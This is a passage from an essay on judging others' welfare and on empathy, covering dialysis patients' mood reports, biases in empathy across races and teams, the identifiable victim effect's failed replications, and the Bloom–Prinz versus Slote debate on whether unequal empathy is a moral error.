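The hardest explanation to rule out is that the patients use the scale differently. After years of illness, a patient may call an afternoon "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". This is a practical example of Robbins's problem. Some people describe their moods in stronger words than others do, but these differences should largely cancel out in groups of 49. A change in standards caused by the illness would not cancel out. Riis and colleagues accept that they can't rule out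 such a change, but they doubt it, because in related research the gap between patients and others grew when the scale had well-defined points, and persisted on scales that a change in standards should not affect. For such a change to explain the whole error in the healthy people's estimates, the patients would have to have overstated their mood by an average of about one step each time the computer prompted them.

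A more serious doubt is whether these patients were typical. Only 35% of those invited took part, although most of the others completed a short mood questionnaire and averaged 0.74. Later research on dialysis is less encouraging. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, 156 patients answered questions by telephone four times a day for a week, and many reported that their tiredness and mood got worse after treatment. *Understanding the impact of haemodialysis on UK National Health Service patients' well‐being* (Jones, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) notes that depression is particularly common among people whose kidneys have failed. *Quality of life, mental health and health beliefs* reports a worse quality of life among patients who had been on dialysis longer, whereas Riis and colleagues found no relation between mood and years of treatment.

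These findings don't necessarily conflict with patients' average mood being close to that of healthy people. A group's average can look normal even when its members feel wretched for a few hours after each session, or when a minority are depressed most of the time. Mood is also only part of how well a life is going. *Real experience of young and middle-aged hemodialysis patients*, which combines 22 interview studies, quotes a man of 44 whose wife divorced him within two years because of the cost of his illness. He might have recorded an ordinary mood on most afternoons and still have been right that he had lost a great deal because of dialysis. The evidence supports the conclusion that healthy people greatly exaggerate how miserable dialysis would make them.

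### Imagining oneself disabled

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Jackie Leach Scully argued in 2007 that when people without a disability imagine being disabled, they mostly reveal their own fears. Suppose Joan tries to judge how well life is going for a man who has been blind from birth by imagining that she can't see. She starts from her own life and removes sight from it, so she dreads things that could happen to her, such as losing her job, getting lost in her street and never again seeing her sister's face. None of these things has happened to the man. He has skills that she lacks, a home arranged to suit him and friends he knows by their voices.

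This is projection, but it is unusually hard to correct. Harsanyi would tell Joan to imagine having the man's tastes and upbringing as well as his blindness. She can tell herself that he is used to being blind. The healthy people in the dialysis study could likewise tell themselves that they had been on the machine for a year, but they still predicted misery. Joan's sense of what a good day is like depends on a body that can see, and she can't change that by deciding to. People have long tried and failed to do this in a more extreme case, Nagel's bat.

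The dialysis figures support Mackenzie and Scully, though most of the patients had become ill as adults and knew what they had lost. Someone disabled from birth may not think of her condition as a loss, so an outsider's estimate could be even less accurate. But *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999), a review of research on noise, imprisonment, bereavement and disability, discusses circumstances that impede adaptation as well as ones that promote it, so outsiders who expect a condition to be miserable will sometimes be right.

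The usual reply to Mackenzie and Scully is that people's testimony about their own condition can also mislead, because people with low expectations may be content with little. A woman who was never allowed to go to school may say sincerely that she doesn't miss it, but few would conclude that she has lost nothing. For this reason, Adler thinks that preferences count as evidence of welfare only if the person is well informed and knows, for example, whether the preferences come from indoctrination or from adapting to bad circumstances. A disabled person may describe her life as good partly because she has stopped wanting things that the world has made difficult for her.

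The reply is correct, but evidence that reports of contentment are sometimes too cheerful is not evidence that the dread an outsider feels when imagining such a life is accurate. The reply also applies to everyone, since healthy people have adapted to lacking things they never had, and nobody thinks a stranger should overrule their reports for that reason. An outsider who suspects that someone has lowered her hopes needs evidence about her life, such as what she once wanted and why she stopped wanting it, and most of that evidence will have to come from her.

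### Which questions testimony can answer

Patients in the dialysis study were accurate about their own week but overestimated how happy they would have been if healthy. So a person can know best how her life is going and still misjudge how it would have gone otherwise. Policy often depends on the second judgment, as when a health service wants to know how much better people would feel if they never needed dialysis. Healthy people's estimates imply a gain of 1.05 points, from −0.38 on dialysis to 0.67 in a typical week. The patients' estimates imply a gain of 0.55. The moods the two groups recorded differed by 0.13. If mood were all that mattered, a service that relied on healthy people's estimates would value the gain at about eight times what the recorded moods suggest. Riis and colleagues warn that errors like this could draw money away from conditions that do make people miserable, and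 suggest that attending to patients' actual moods might change how policymakers rank paraplegia against depression.

Mood reports can't settle the whole question, as the divorced man's case shows. Economists distinguish experience utility, which is how life feels as people live it, from decision utility, which is the weight people give to outcomes when they choose. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) discusses the part each should play in public policy when people adapt. The patients who thought they would have been happier without kidney disease may have been wrong about their mood but right to want healthy kidneys for the sake of their work, their freedom to travel or their marriages. An interviewer who asks only how pleasant the last hour was won't learn about these reasons.

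Joan can't easily compare Maria's "I'm managing" with Peter's "I'm desperate," because Maria may use mild words for what Peter would call despair. Joan will learn more if she asks them both the same concrete questions, such as how many nights they slept badly last week, whether they can pay next month's rent and what they have had to give up. She will still rely on her own reactions to understand why a sleepless night is bad, and she will still assume that it is roughly as bad for Maria as for Peter, but she will no longer have to guess how many each of them had.

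## Evidence that empathy favours some people over others

Joan may learn from her questions that Maria is worse off than Peter and still spend her evenings helping Peter. Her empathy may have caused this unequal concern, if imagining his fear moved her to favour him. But she may already have been fond of him after years at the next desk. That fondness could explain both why she felt more for him and why she helped him, and she might have helped him just as much without empathy.

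Psychologists use random assignment to test separately whether empathy causes unequal concern and whether loyalty shapes empathy. For the first, they ask a random half of the participants to imagine a child's feelings, then see whether that half favours the child more than the other half does. For the second, they sort people into teams at random and ask how they feel about each team's misfortunes. Studies of existing groups, such as races or nations, cannot test either idea cleanly, because such groups also differ in familiarity, status and history.

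### Pain in the face of another race

In *Do You Feel My Pain?* (2009), Xiaojing Xu, Shihui Han and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 Chinese and 16 white students as they watched short films of Chinese and white faces. In each film, either a needle pierced the cheek or a cotton swab touched it. The needle raised activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds when people are in pain themselves. The rise was smaller for faces of the other race, by about the same amount in Chinese and white students.

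The researchers took this activity as an indirect sign of affective sharing. Decety thinks such responses reflect threat, so a weaker one might mean only that the viewer was less alarmed. The students also had no chance to help anyone, so the results are not evidence about concern.

Other scanning studies have given different results. Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, cite one in which white participants responded equally to the suffering of white and Black people. They suggest that white Americans see Asians as competitors more than they do Black people, and that competition weakens empathy. They offered this explanation after the fact, but went on to test it.

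*Ethnicity, minority status, and inter-group bias* (Saarinen, Keltikangas-Järvinen and Ravaja, 2023) pooled 50 sets of brain scans from 1,211 people. Members of ethnic majorities responded differently to minority faces than to majority faces, but members of minorities showed no such difference. The pooled studies covered many tasks besides watching pain. Some of the brain regions involved deal with recognising faces and paying attention, so part of the difference may come from how closely people look, before they feel anything.

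Han, in *Neurocognitive Basis of Racial Ingroup Bias in Empathy*, reports that the racial gap in responses to pain appears in several ethnic groups. But Zuo and Han found in 2013 that Chinese people who had lived for a long time in America or Europe responded about equally to Asian and white people in pain. This fits the pooled results, since those people had belonged to a minority, but they had also seen many white faces, and the study can't show which mattered. *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* (2018) reports that assigning people to arbitrary teams changed the racial gap, which would be surprising if the gap were a fixed reaction to skin colour.

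*The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* describes a brain-scanning experiment by Grit Hein and colleagues that looked at helping. Sports fans saw supporters of their own team and of a rival team receive painful stimulation. The anterior insula, a region that responds to one's own pain, was more active when the victim supported the same team. Fans with more of this activity were also more willing to take on some of a fellow supporter's pain than a rival's. When a rival was in pain, a region that psychologists associate with pleasure became more active. Affective sharing and unequal helping went together here, but devotion to the team could have caused both.

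### Teams formed at random

Cikara and colleagues invented two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, to avoid the history that real groups have. They recruited 320 Americans online and told them that a personality test had placed them on one of the teams, but the placement was random. Some participants read that only the first team to finish 100 puzzles would win extra money. Others read that both teams would win once they had finished 200 between them, and the rest read that each team could win regardless of how the other did.

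Participants then read about small events in other players' lives, such as eating a really good sandwich or getting soaked by a taxi driving through a puddle. After each one, they used two sliders to rate how bad and how good it made them feel. The events were unrelated to the puzzles.

The table shows the gap between feelings about the two teams, in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a gap of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

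| Reaction | Teams competing | Teams independent | Teams cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling bad about a misfortune (stronger for own team) | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12, may be chance |
| Feeling good about good fortune (stronger for own team) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Feeling good about a misfortune (stronger for other team) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11, may be chance |
| Feeling bad about good fortune (stronger for other team) | 0.41 | 0.06, may be chance | 0.03, may be chance |

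Cikara and colleagues define empathy as feeling an emotion that matches another person's and is caused by it, which is close to affective sharing. But their sliders can't distinguish sharing from concern, because someone who only feels sorry for a soaked stranger will also report feeling bad.

The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks. The researchers dropped 118 of the 320 participants for failing attention checks. Of those dropped, 74 had given the wrong answer about how the teams were related. Only two of the 74 were in the competing condition, and almost all the others thought the teams were competing when they weren't. The people left in the independent and cooperating conditions were therefore those who had taken in an unusual instruction. The gaps within each column don't have this problem, because each participant rated both teams.

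In a further version, 57 people on competing teams rated how good or bad each event made the player feel, instead of how they felt about it themselves. They gave the same answers for both teams. They knew that a soaked Rattler was as miserable as a soaked Eagle but minded less, so their feelings were unequal without their judgments being systematically wrong. Cikara and colleagues say that by "bias" they mean a preference, not a mistake. Group loyalty can affect beliefs too, as it did when students in the Michigan cold judged a lost campaigner.

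People may feel more empathy for their own team than for a rival team because they are warmer towards their own side or colder towards the other. To find out which, Cikara and colleagues gave 48 people on competing teams additional stories about players who belonged to neither team. Participants felt about as bad for these outsiders as for their own teammates (a difference of 0.04) but less bad for the other team (0.57 below the outsiders). They took similar pleasure in the misfortunes of teammates and outsiders, and more in those of the other team. In this study, then, the gap came from reduced sympathy for rivals. Studies of race have sometimes reported extra empathy for one's own group instead, but few of them included people from neither group for comparison.

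Beating the other team did not restore sympathy for it. In two experiments with 45 and 49 people, participants rated half of the stories, learned that their team had pulled ahead by 97 to 92 or had won by 100 to 92, and then rated the rest. The gap between their reactions to the two teams stayed about the same, at a modest 6 to 8 points on a 100-point slider for most reactions. With samples this small, the experiments could have missed a moderate change.

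Making the teams look less separate worked better. Another 72 people saw a diagram of dots, coloured by team, that supposedly showed how the players were connected. The gap between how bad people felt about their own team's misfortunes and the other team's was 0.90 when the colours formed separate clusters and 0.43 when they were mixed together. People also took less pleasure in the other team's misfortunes when the colours were mixed, but were no less displeased by its good fortune.

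These experiments show that being on a team causes people to feel less empathy for its rivals, even when the team was formed minutes earlier and they know only its name. The experiments didn't require anyone to help, so they don't show how this difference in empathy would affect what people do.

### Warmth towards one's own group

In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) studied empathy in real conflicts. They asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. They measured people's general empathic concern, their empathy for their own group and their empathy for the other group. They expected the difference between the last two, which they call parochial empathy, to predict attitudes better than general concern.

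In all three samples, people who felt more empathy for the out-group were more willing to help its members and less willing to let them come to harm. People who felt more empathy for their own group were less willing to help out-group members and more willing to see them harmed. Both patterns held when the researchers controlled for general empathic concern.

A person who feels more empathy for every group can still be less supportive of one of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that support for refugees rises by one point for each point of empathy with refugees and falls by one for each point of empathy with Hungarians. Anna feels 9 points of empathy for Hungarians and 6 for refugees, and her brother feels 5 for both. Her support for refugees is 3 points lower than his, although she feels more empathy for both groups. A campaign that raised her empathy for both groups equally would not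 change her support.

Bruneau and colleagues did not assign people to feel more or less empathy, so their results can't show that the gap in empathy produced the hostility. For example, a belief that refugees are dangerous could lead someone both to feel little empathy for them and to want to keep them out.

In *Minding the Gap* (2015), the same three researchers tried to narrow the gap in empathy. They succeeded both by giving short descriptions of the people in the stories and by drawing attention away from those people's group and towards their thoughts. The descriptions worked by weakening the distinction between groups, but did not raise overall empathy. The researchers add that longer, more absorbing stories may still raise it.

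### Moving one child up the list

The clearest evidence that empathy itself can cause unequal treatment comes from two experiments in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995). In both, participants made an allocation that affected other people's welfare, and the researchers induced only some participants to feel empathy for one of those people.

In the second experiment, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness. A charity could give her a drug that would make the rest of her life more comfortable, but she was on a waiting list behind children with a stronger claim to it. Before the interview, some participants read an instruction to stay objective, and others read one to imagine how Sheri felt. They could then move her into the group that would get help immediately, which would make the other children wait longer. About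 a third of the objective listeners moved her, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

Participants who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair and less moral. It is hard to explain their choice as a mistaken belief about Sheri's needs, because they knew the choice was unfair.

Batson and colleagues asked participants to take Sheri's perspective in order to produce empathic concern for her. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson argues that such concern creates a wish to improve the other person's welfare for its own sake, and the experiment supports him on that point. But participants who acted on this wish harmed the children ahead of Sheri on the waiting list, because they felt no such concern for them.

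Asking participants to imagine Sheri's feelings may also have suggested that the researchers expected them to help her. Participants heard only Sheri's voice and knew the other children only as places on a list, so the experiment shows what happens when someone empathises with one of several people who have claims. Hearing from the child at the top of the list as well might have reduced the favouritism, or might simply have made the choice more painful.

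### Sharing a feeling and wanting to help

Batson's results are about people who feel concern for someone, and they may not hold for people who share that person's feelings. Jillian Jordan, Dorsa Amir and Paul Bloom examined the difference in *Are Empathy and Concern Psychologically Distinct?* (2016). They wrote questionnaires about how much people take on the feelings they believe others have, and compared the answers with a standard measure of concern and with cooperative and altruistic behaviour.

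Answers about sharing other people's feelings and about concern for them formed separate clusters, so someone could score high on one and low on the other. People with more concern behaved more generously. Once concern was taken into account, people who shared others' feelings more were no more generous, and in some of the studies they were less so.

If affective sharing has little to do with helping, uneven sharing may matter less than the brain scans suggest. A white student whose brain responds weakly to a Chinese face in pain could still be just as willing to help. But the evidence that sharing has little to do with helping is correlational, and it compares different people rather than tracking what happens when one person comes to share a feeling. People who tend to absorb others' moods may also feel a good deal of personal distress, which could hide any benefit of sharing. The fans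 in Hein's study are a partial exception, since the brain activity that the researchers interpreted as sharing did predict whom the fans would help.

### One starving child or three million

People seem to give more to help one victim whose name and face they know than to help many described only by statistics. Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*. In 1987 the American public sent over $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas.

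Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested the effect with real money. They paid each of 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills to complete a survey about technology, then gave each a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children and an envelope for the money. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

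In a later study with 165 people, the researchers replaced the lesson with a short set of questions. Some people did arithmetic, and others wrote down how they felt when they heard words such as "baby".

| What donors did before reading the letter | Average gift, letter about Rokia | Average gift, letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first study) | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Read the lesson (first study) | $1.36 | $1.26 |
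| Answered questions about feelings (later study) | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Did arithmetic (later study) | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Thinking analytically reduced gifts to Rokia and did not raise gifts to the millions. In a study of 159 people, adding statistics to Rokia's story similarly cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. The first lesson might have hinted that people give too much to single victims, so the researchers also tested a version saying that people react less strongly to statistics. In that study, with 99 people, the wording made no difference.

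Whether empathy explained the difference is much less clear. In the first study, participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, how far they had a moral duty to help, and how appropriate it was to give, so the measure mixed empathic concern with moral judgment. Neither the combined ratings nor the answers to any single question differed reliably between people who read about Rokia and people who read the statistics. The ratings did predict gifts better among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). The researchers took this to mean that people acted on their sympathy more when they read about a single child, though each group had only about thirty people.

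The identifiable victim effect now looks doubtful. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the original study online with about a thousand people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, and FORRT's replication database lists this as a failed replication in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. The kind of victim explained about 6% of the variation in gifts in the original study but none in the replication, where the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%.

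The rest of the literature also suggests that identifying a victim has little effect on helping. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between the two. The three largest experiments found almost no effect, and in one of them, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results to allow for journals' preference for positive findings. They estimated a correlation of 0.002 and found that the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

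An online survey can't reproduce the experience of holding five dollar bills and an envelope. But the combined experiments used a range of methods, and an effect that appears in only one setting can't explain much about charity in general. The $700,000 given to Baby Jessica was also a response to a national news story. Millions of people had heard about her, so small gifts from a tiny fraction of them would have been enough to reach that total.

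A related claim is that people feel more for one named child than for a group. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported this in 2005, after asking Israeli students about sick children who needed an expensive drug. Researchers who repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans found no difference between one child and eight, or between children with and without names and photographs. Participants imagined having earned five dollars and on average offered about three in every condition, even though the drug would cost $500,000 whether it saved one child or eight.

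The same researchers gave some participants the names of Russian children instead of American ones. Americans offered less to the Russian children, and reported less sympathy and compassion for them, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each case. This is further evidence that nationality shapes empathic concern. The gifts were hypothetical, but the sample was large and the researchers had published their plan in advance. A child's nationality seems more likely than her photograph to affect donors.

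### Chimpanzees, sharks and ticks

*Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) extended the question to living things in general. European participants each saw 22 pairs of photographs, drawn from 52 species. For each pair, one group of 1,134 adults chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better. Another group of 1,213 chose which of the two they would save if both were about to die.

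The first question measures people's confidence in their perspective taking, and the second measures their concern through a choice. A species' score on each question was the share of pairings in which people picked it. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 for being understood and from 0.08 to 0.79 for being saved. Both fell steadily with the time since the species' ancestors separated from ours, up to roughly 600 million years. Beyond that they stopped falling, so people felt about as distant from a mushroom as from a tree. The two scores had a correlation of 0.87 across the 52 species.

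Some species did not fit the pattern. The tick got much less concern than other animals equally remote from us, and the oak got much more than other plants. The great white shark also got a lot of concern for such a dangerous animal, perhaps because people prefer large creatures. Whether participants ate meat had more effect on which species they would save than on which they thought they understood. Miralles and colleagues conclude that people decide which species to save based on their ethical views and their knowledge of the species as well as intuitive empathy.

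Feeling able to understand an animal and caring about it may both come from the animal having a face, limbs and eyes like ours, which is how the researchers explain the high correlation between the two across species. The correlation therefore doesn't show that feeling able to understand an animal makes people care about it. People can also misread an animal they feel able to understand. A chimpanzee that bares its teeth looks to most people as if it is smiling, but it is often afraid.

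Unequal concern is also harder to show here, because the organisms' interests probably weren't equal. An oak presumably has no feelings, and people who save a chimpanzee before a scallop may sensibly believe that the chimpanzee has more to lose. The pattern is more troubling among animals that can probably suffer but don't look as if they do, such as fish. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, argues that the preference can change, and that people often feel more compassion when they learn about the intelligence of octopuses or the way some fish care for their young.

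### When having been there reduces compassion

The new mothers in Hodges's study felt the most empathy towards people in trouble they had known themselves, as we might expect if empathy favours people like ourselves. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (2015), by Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren, reports an exception.

Their first study took place at a "polar plunge", where people jump into the icy water of Lake Michigan in March. Participants read about Pat, who had meant to take part but lost his nerve at the last minute. Those who read about him a week after jumping felt less compassion and more contempt than those who read about him beforehand. In another study, over 200 people read about a man who couldn't find work and eventually sold drugs to pay his bills. People who had overcome unemployment judged him more harshly than people who were unemployed at the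 time or had never lost a job.

A third study shows why this doesn't contradict the findings on new mothers. Participants read about a bullied teenager who either coped well or lashed out violently. Those who had been bullied themselves felt more compassion than others did for the teenager who coped, but less for the one who lashed out. Ruttan and colleagues suggest that people forget how hard an ordeal was but remember that they overcame it, and so conclude that it can't be that hard. Forgetting the pain is one of Loewenstein's cold-hot gaps.

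These studies measured empathic concern. Except in the plunge study, the researchers compared people with different pasts, who may also have differed in other ways. Someone who has escaped unemployment may have had more savings or better luck, and may hold stricter views about work. Still, the finding counts against a simple rule that people care more about those who resemble them. If Joan had once lost a job and found another within a month, she might be the kindest person in the office to Peter for the first few weeks but the least patient with him after six months.

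Most people expect someone who has been bullied to show a bullied teenager more compassion, not less. When Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people who would show the most, 99 chose someone who had been bullied.

### Choosing whom to empathise with

Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, argued in *Empathy: A Motivated Account* (2014) that people often have some control over their empathy, although the evidence above might suggest that it is a reflex that responds only to some people. They seek it out when they expect it to bring pleasant feelings, closer relationships or a good reputation. They avoid it when it would be painful, might require them to give something up, or would get in the way of competing.

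On this account, people can regulate their empathy in several ways. They can avoid situations that would evoke it, as when a commuter crosses the road before reaching a beggar. They can also turn their attention elsewhere, or decide that the beggar brought his trouble on himself. A lack of empathy for an out-group would then result partly from many small decisions that people may barely notice making.

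The view fits how the Eagles and the Rattlers behaved during the contest, when feeling sorry for a rival was inconvenient, but it fits less well with what happened afterwards. Once a team had won, its members had nothing to lose by sympathising with a defeated player who had sat in chewing gum, yet the gap in sympathy that competition had helped create didn't shrink. They may have been enjoying the victory, or the habit of treating the others as opponents may have outlasted the contest.

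Better evidence comes from experiments that let people avoid empathy. In 1994 Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd told students that they would have a chance to help a homeless man and let them choose which version of his appeal to hear. Students who expected helping to take a lot of time were less likely to choose the version that would make them feel for him, apparently because they foresaw that the feeling would make it hard to refuse.

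In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne used this idea to explain why people may feel less compassion for many victims than for one. Their participants read about either one or eight suffering children and reported how much compassion they felt. People reported less for eight than for one only when they expected the researchers to ask them for a donation. In a further experiment, the drop appeared among people who were skilled at controlling their emotions, as expected if people hold back their compassion rather than reach a limit on what they can feel. The replication with 1,835 Americans found no drop from one child to eight, even though it asked about giving, so the effect that Cameron and Payne set out to explain may be rare.

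Cameron and colleagues later tested whether people avoid empathy when all it requires is effort. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019) reports 11 studies with 1,204 participants in total. On each round, participants chose to draw from one of two decks of cards with photographs of people. For one deck, they had to describe the person's outward features, such as age and sex. For the other, they had to try to feel what the person was feeling and then describe it. The task therefore measured willingness to engage in affective sharing when no one would be asked for money.

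On average, people chose the empathy deck about 35% of the time. Those who found empathy more tiring and unpleasant, and who thought they were worse at it, avoided the deck more. People also avoided it when the emotions were happy, so avoiding sadness can't be the whole reason. When the researchers told some participants that they were better at the empathy task than 95% of other people, those participants no longer avoided the deck.

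The experiment may show only that people prefer easy tasks, since saying that a woman in a photograph is about forty is easier than saying what she feels. Cameron and colleagues would largely agree, because they claim that empathy takes mental work and that people weigh whether it is worth doing. But this possibility limits what we can conclude about everyday life, where people seldom choose between empathising with a friend and describing her appearance.

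Confidence seems to matter outside the laboratory task too. Karina Schumann, Zaki and the psychologist Carol Dweck found in 2014 that people made more effort when empathising was hard if they believed, or the researchers had led them to believe, that empathy can be developed. For example, they spent longer listening to a person of another race tell an emotional story. People empathised less with the out-group partly because they made less effort, and this belief narrowed the gap.

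If empathy is partly a choice, loyalty and empathy can strengthen each other. Joan's fondness for Peter makes her willing to picture him opening the letter. Picturing it moves her to help him, as imagining Sheri's feelings moved Batson's participants, and an evening spent on his applications will probably leave her fonder of him. Joan has never pictured Maria at her kitchen table, so each time she favours Peter over Maria a little more, even though she knows exactly how many nights Maria slept badly last week. Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz argue from findings like these that people should rely on empathy less. Zaki thinks that people can choose to extend it, as Joan could start to do by calling Maria.

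## Whether unequal empathy is a moral error

Joan knows that Maria is worse off than Peter, but she helps Peter because she feels more for him, as he sits at the next desk. If this is wrong, her mistake could be feeling more for Peter, or only letting that feeling decide whom she helps. Prinz and Bloom, the best-known critics of empathy, mostly object to letting the feeling decide.

### The argument against relying on empathy

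Prinz published his objections in two papers in 2011, and Bloom expanded on them in a book five years later. Bloom (2016), in *Against Empathy*, a talk about the book, explained that he objects only to affective sharing. He is in favour of compassion, his word for empathic concern, and he regards understanding other people as a kind of intelligence that serves con men and torturers as well as doctors. Put in steps, the argument he shares with Prinz is:

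1. People empathise more with those who are near them, resemble them or look appealing, and more with one person they can picture than with a crowd.
2. None of this affects how much anyone's welfare matters.
3. So when people let empathy decide whom to help, some get more help than they should and others get less.
4. People have other motives for helping that do better.
5. So they should not rely on empathy to decide whom to help.

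Prinz's evidence that empathy is uneven comes from experiments and news coverage, and the LessWrong post *Not By Empathy Alone* reproduces much of it. College students felt more concern for children, dogs and puppies than for other students. Jurors in mock trials recommended harsher sentences when victims were sad and lighter ones when defendants were sad. In a study about someone who might have hepatitis, empathy made people more willing to offer support only if the person shared their sexual orientation. Americans responded generously to Hurricane Katrina, which killed 1,836 people in 2005, but gave little attention to an earthquake in Java that killed 5,782 a year later.

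The comparison of disasters is weak evidence about empathy, since the victims of Katrina were Americans and their own government had to run the rescue. The claim that people care more about a single face than about many victims also looks weak, now that large experiments have found no such preference. The evidence that people empathize more with those like themselves is much better, because people feel less for members of a rival team even when the teams were formed only minutes earlier.

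Prinz also argues that people can make moral judgments without empathy. Most people think that a surgeon must not kill a healthy man to save five patients who need his organs, although they presumably feel more empathy for the five together than for the one. They also disapprove of tax evasion without picturing anyone it harms. If Prinz is right, people who stopped using empathy as a guide would still have moral views to act on.

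### A vaccine that kills one child and saves thirty-six

Bloom's clearest example of the harm is an imaginary vaccination programme in which a little girl falls ill and dies. He expects officials to shut the programme down, even if it saves many more children than it kills. He gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate how harmful that mistake could be. Suppose a disease would kill 40 of every million unvaccinated children each year, and vaccinating them would prevent 36 of those deaths but kill one child in a million.

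| For every million children | Killed by the disease | Killed by the vaccine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Without it | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Ending the programme would save one child a year, but 36 others would die. People can learn the girl's name and see her parents on the news, but while the programme runs, nobody can tell which 36 of the million children would have died without it.

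Now suppose the disease has almost disappeared and would kill only one unvaccinated child in two million. For every two million children, the vaccine would then prevent about one death and cause two, so officials should stop using it. The girl's death would be just as sad, and her parents just as easy to empathise with. People guided by that empathy would want to end the programme in both cases, and in the second they would be right by luck. As with Zilsel's bombed town, the feeling would be the same whichever answer is true, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

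Empathy is only one possible cause of such mistakes. Bloom accepts that views on vaccination have become a sign of political loyalty, and he credits Benjamin Franklin with observing that parents feel worse about an illness they caused by vaccinating than about one they failed to prevent. The false belief that vaccines cause autism is a factual mistake, which a parent could make without empathy.

A defender of empathy could also reply that the 36 children are anonymous only until the programme ends. The next year, 40 children would die instead of five, and reporters would cover those deaths too. Empathy might then lead people to restart the programme, but only after 35 additional children had died.

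Bloom thinks something similar happened in Massachusetts in the 1980s, when a prisoner called Willie Horton committed assault and rape after the state let him out on furlough. The state ended the furlough programme, and the scandal hurt Governor Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign. According to Bloom, analyses suggested even at the time that the programme was reducing violent crime. Horton's victims were easy to feel for, but nobody could name the people the programme had saved from attack.

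### Whether we owe more to some people than to others

The philosopher Michael Slote argues that nearness is morally relevant. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he holds that an act is wrong if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Even fully developed human empathy is stronger toward some people than others, so he thinks our obligations to those people are correspondingly stronger.

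Slote applies this to Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Singer argues that if you would ruin your expensive shoes to save her, you should give up as much money to save a child far away. Slote replies that someone who watches a child drown shows a much worse lack of empathy than someone who fails to donate, which is why we judge him more harshly. Slote also discusses miners trapped underground. Most people think we should pay to rescue them, even if spending the same money on safety equipment would save more miners in later years. Slote thinks this is the right response to people in danger now, but Bloom considers the same pattern a mistake in the vaccine example.

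Slote's view explains why it would be chilling if a mother felt no more for her own son than for a name on a list. It is harder to defend when empathy follows skin colour or good looks, since nobody owes more to attractive people. Slote could answer that fully developed empathy would not have these biases, but he would then have to say which kinds of unevenness it would keep. If we settle that by asking which kinds of favouritism are justified, empathy no longer explains what we owe.

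Joan can defend some partiality without relying on empathy. She may owe Peter something because he covered for her when she was ill, and she would owe it even if she felt nothing for him. Such a debt gives her a reason to help Peter that she doesn't have for Maria. It does not make his welfare matter more than Maria's, and someone who owed neither of them anything should help Maria.

Bloom accepts a good deal of this. He told Allyson Kirkpatrick in a *Guernica* interview that people will always care more about their families and compatriots than strangers, but he hopes they will at least acknowledge, intellectually, that an African life and an American life are worth the same. He admitted that the charities he supports, such as the Special Olympics, touch his own life. He also thinks empathy belongs in close relationships, and borrows Slote's example of a father who could share his daughter's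 enthusiasm for collecting stamps instead of merely respecting it. Schwitzgebel, in The Splintered Mind's *Empathy, Anger and Richness of Life* (2017), reads Bloom's case as mainly practical and less absolute than its slogans, which seems fair. Bloom also grants that empathy can prompt people to do good, but adds that other things can too, since even a racist appeal might win support for a just war.

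Slote relies on ordinary moral judgments, and psychologists have tested some of these. In two online studies with about 600 people, Zoë Fowler, Kyle Law and Brendan Gaesser (2021) asked participants to judge people who felt equal or unequal empathy for others. Participants thought it morally better to feel more for someone close than for a stranger, but they rated equal empathy highest. So most people seem to share Slote's preference for empathy that favours those close to us, without thinking it ideal. A participant who admires equal empathy in a questionnaire might feel differently if her own father felt no more for her than for a stranger. And even if everyone agreed about unequal empathy, they could still be wrong.

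### Whether other motives are fairer

Prinz thinks that other emotions move people more than empathy does. He cites a review that found only a weak link between empathy and helping, and only when helping required little sacrifice. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that empathy misdirects help, since a weak motive can't do much damage. Both claims could be true if empathy is usually weak but strong when someone deliberately arouses it, as Batson did with Sheri.

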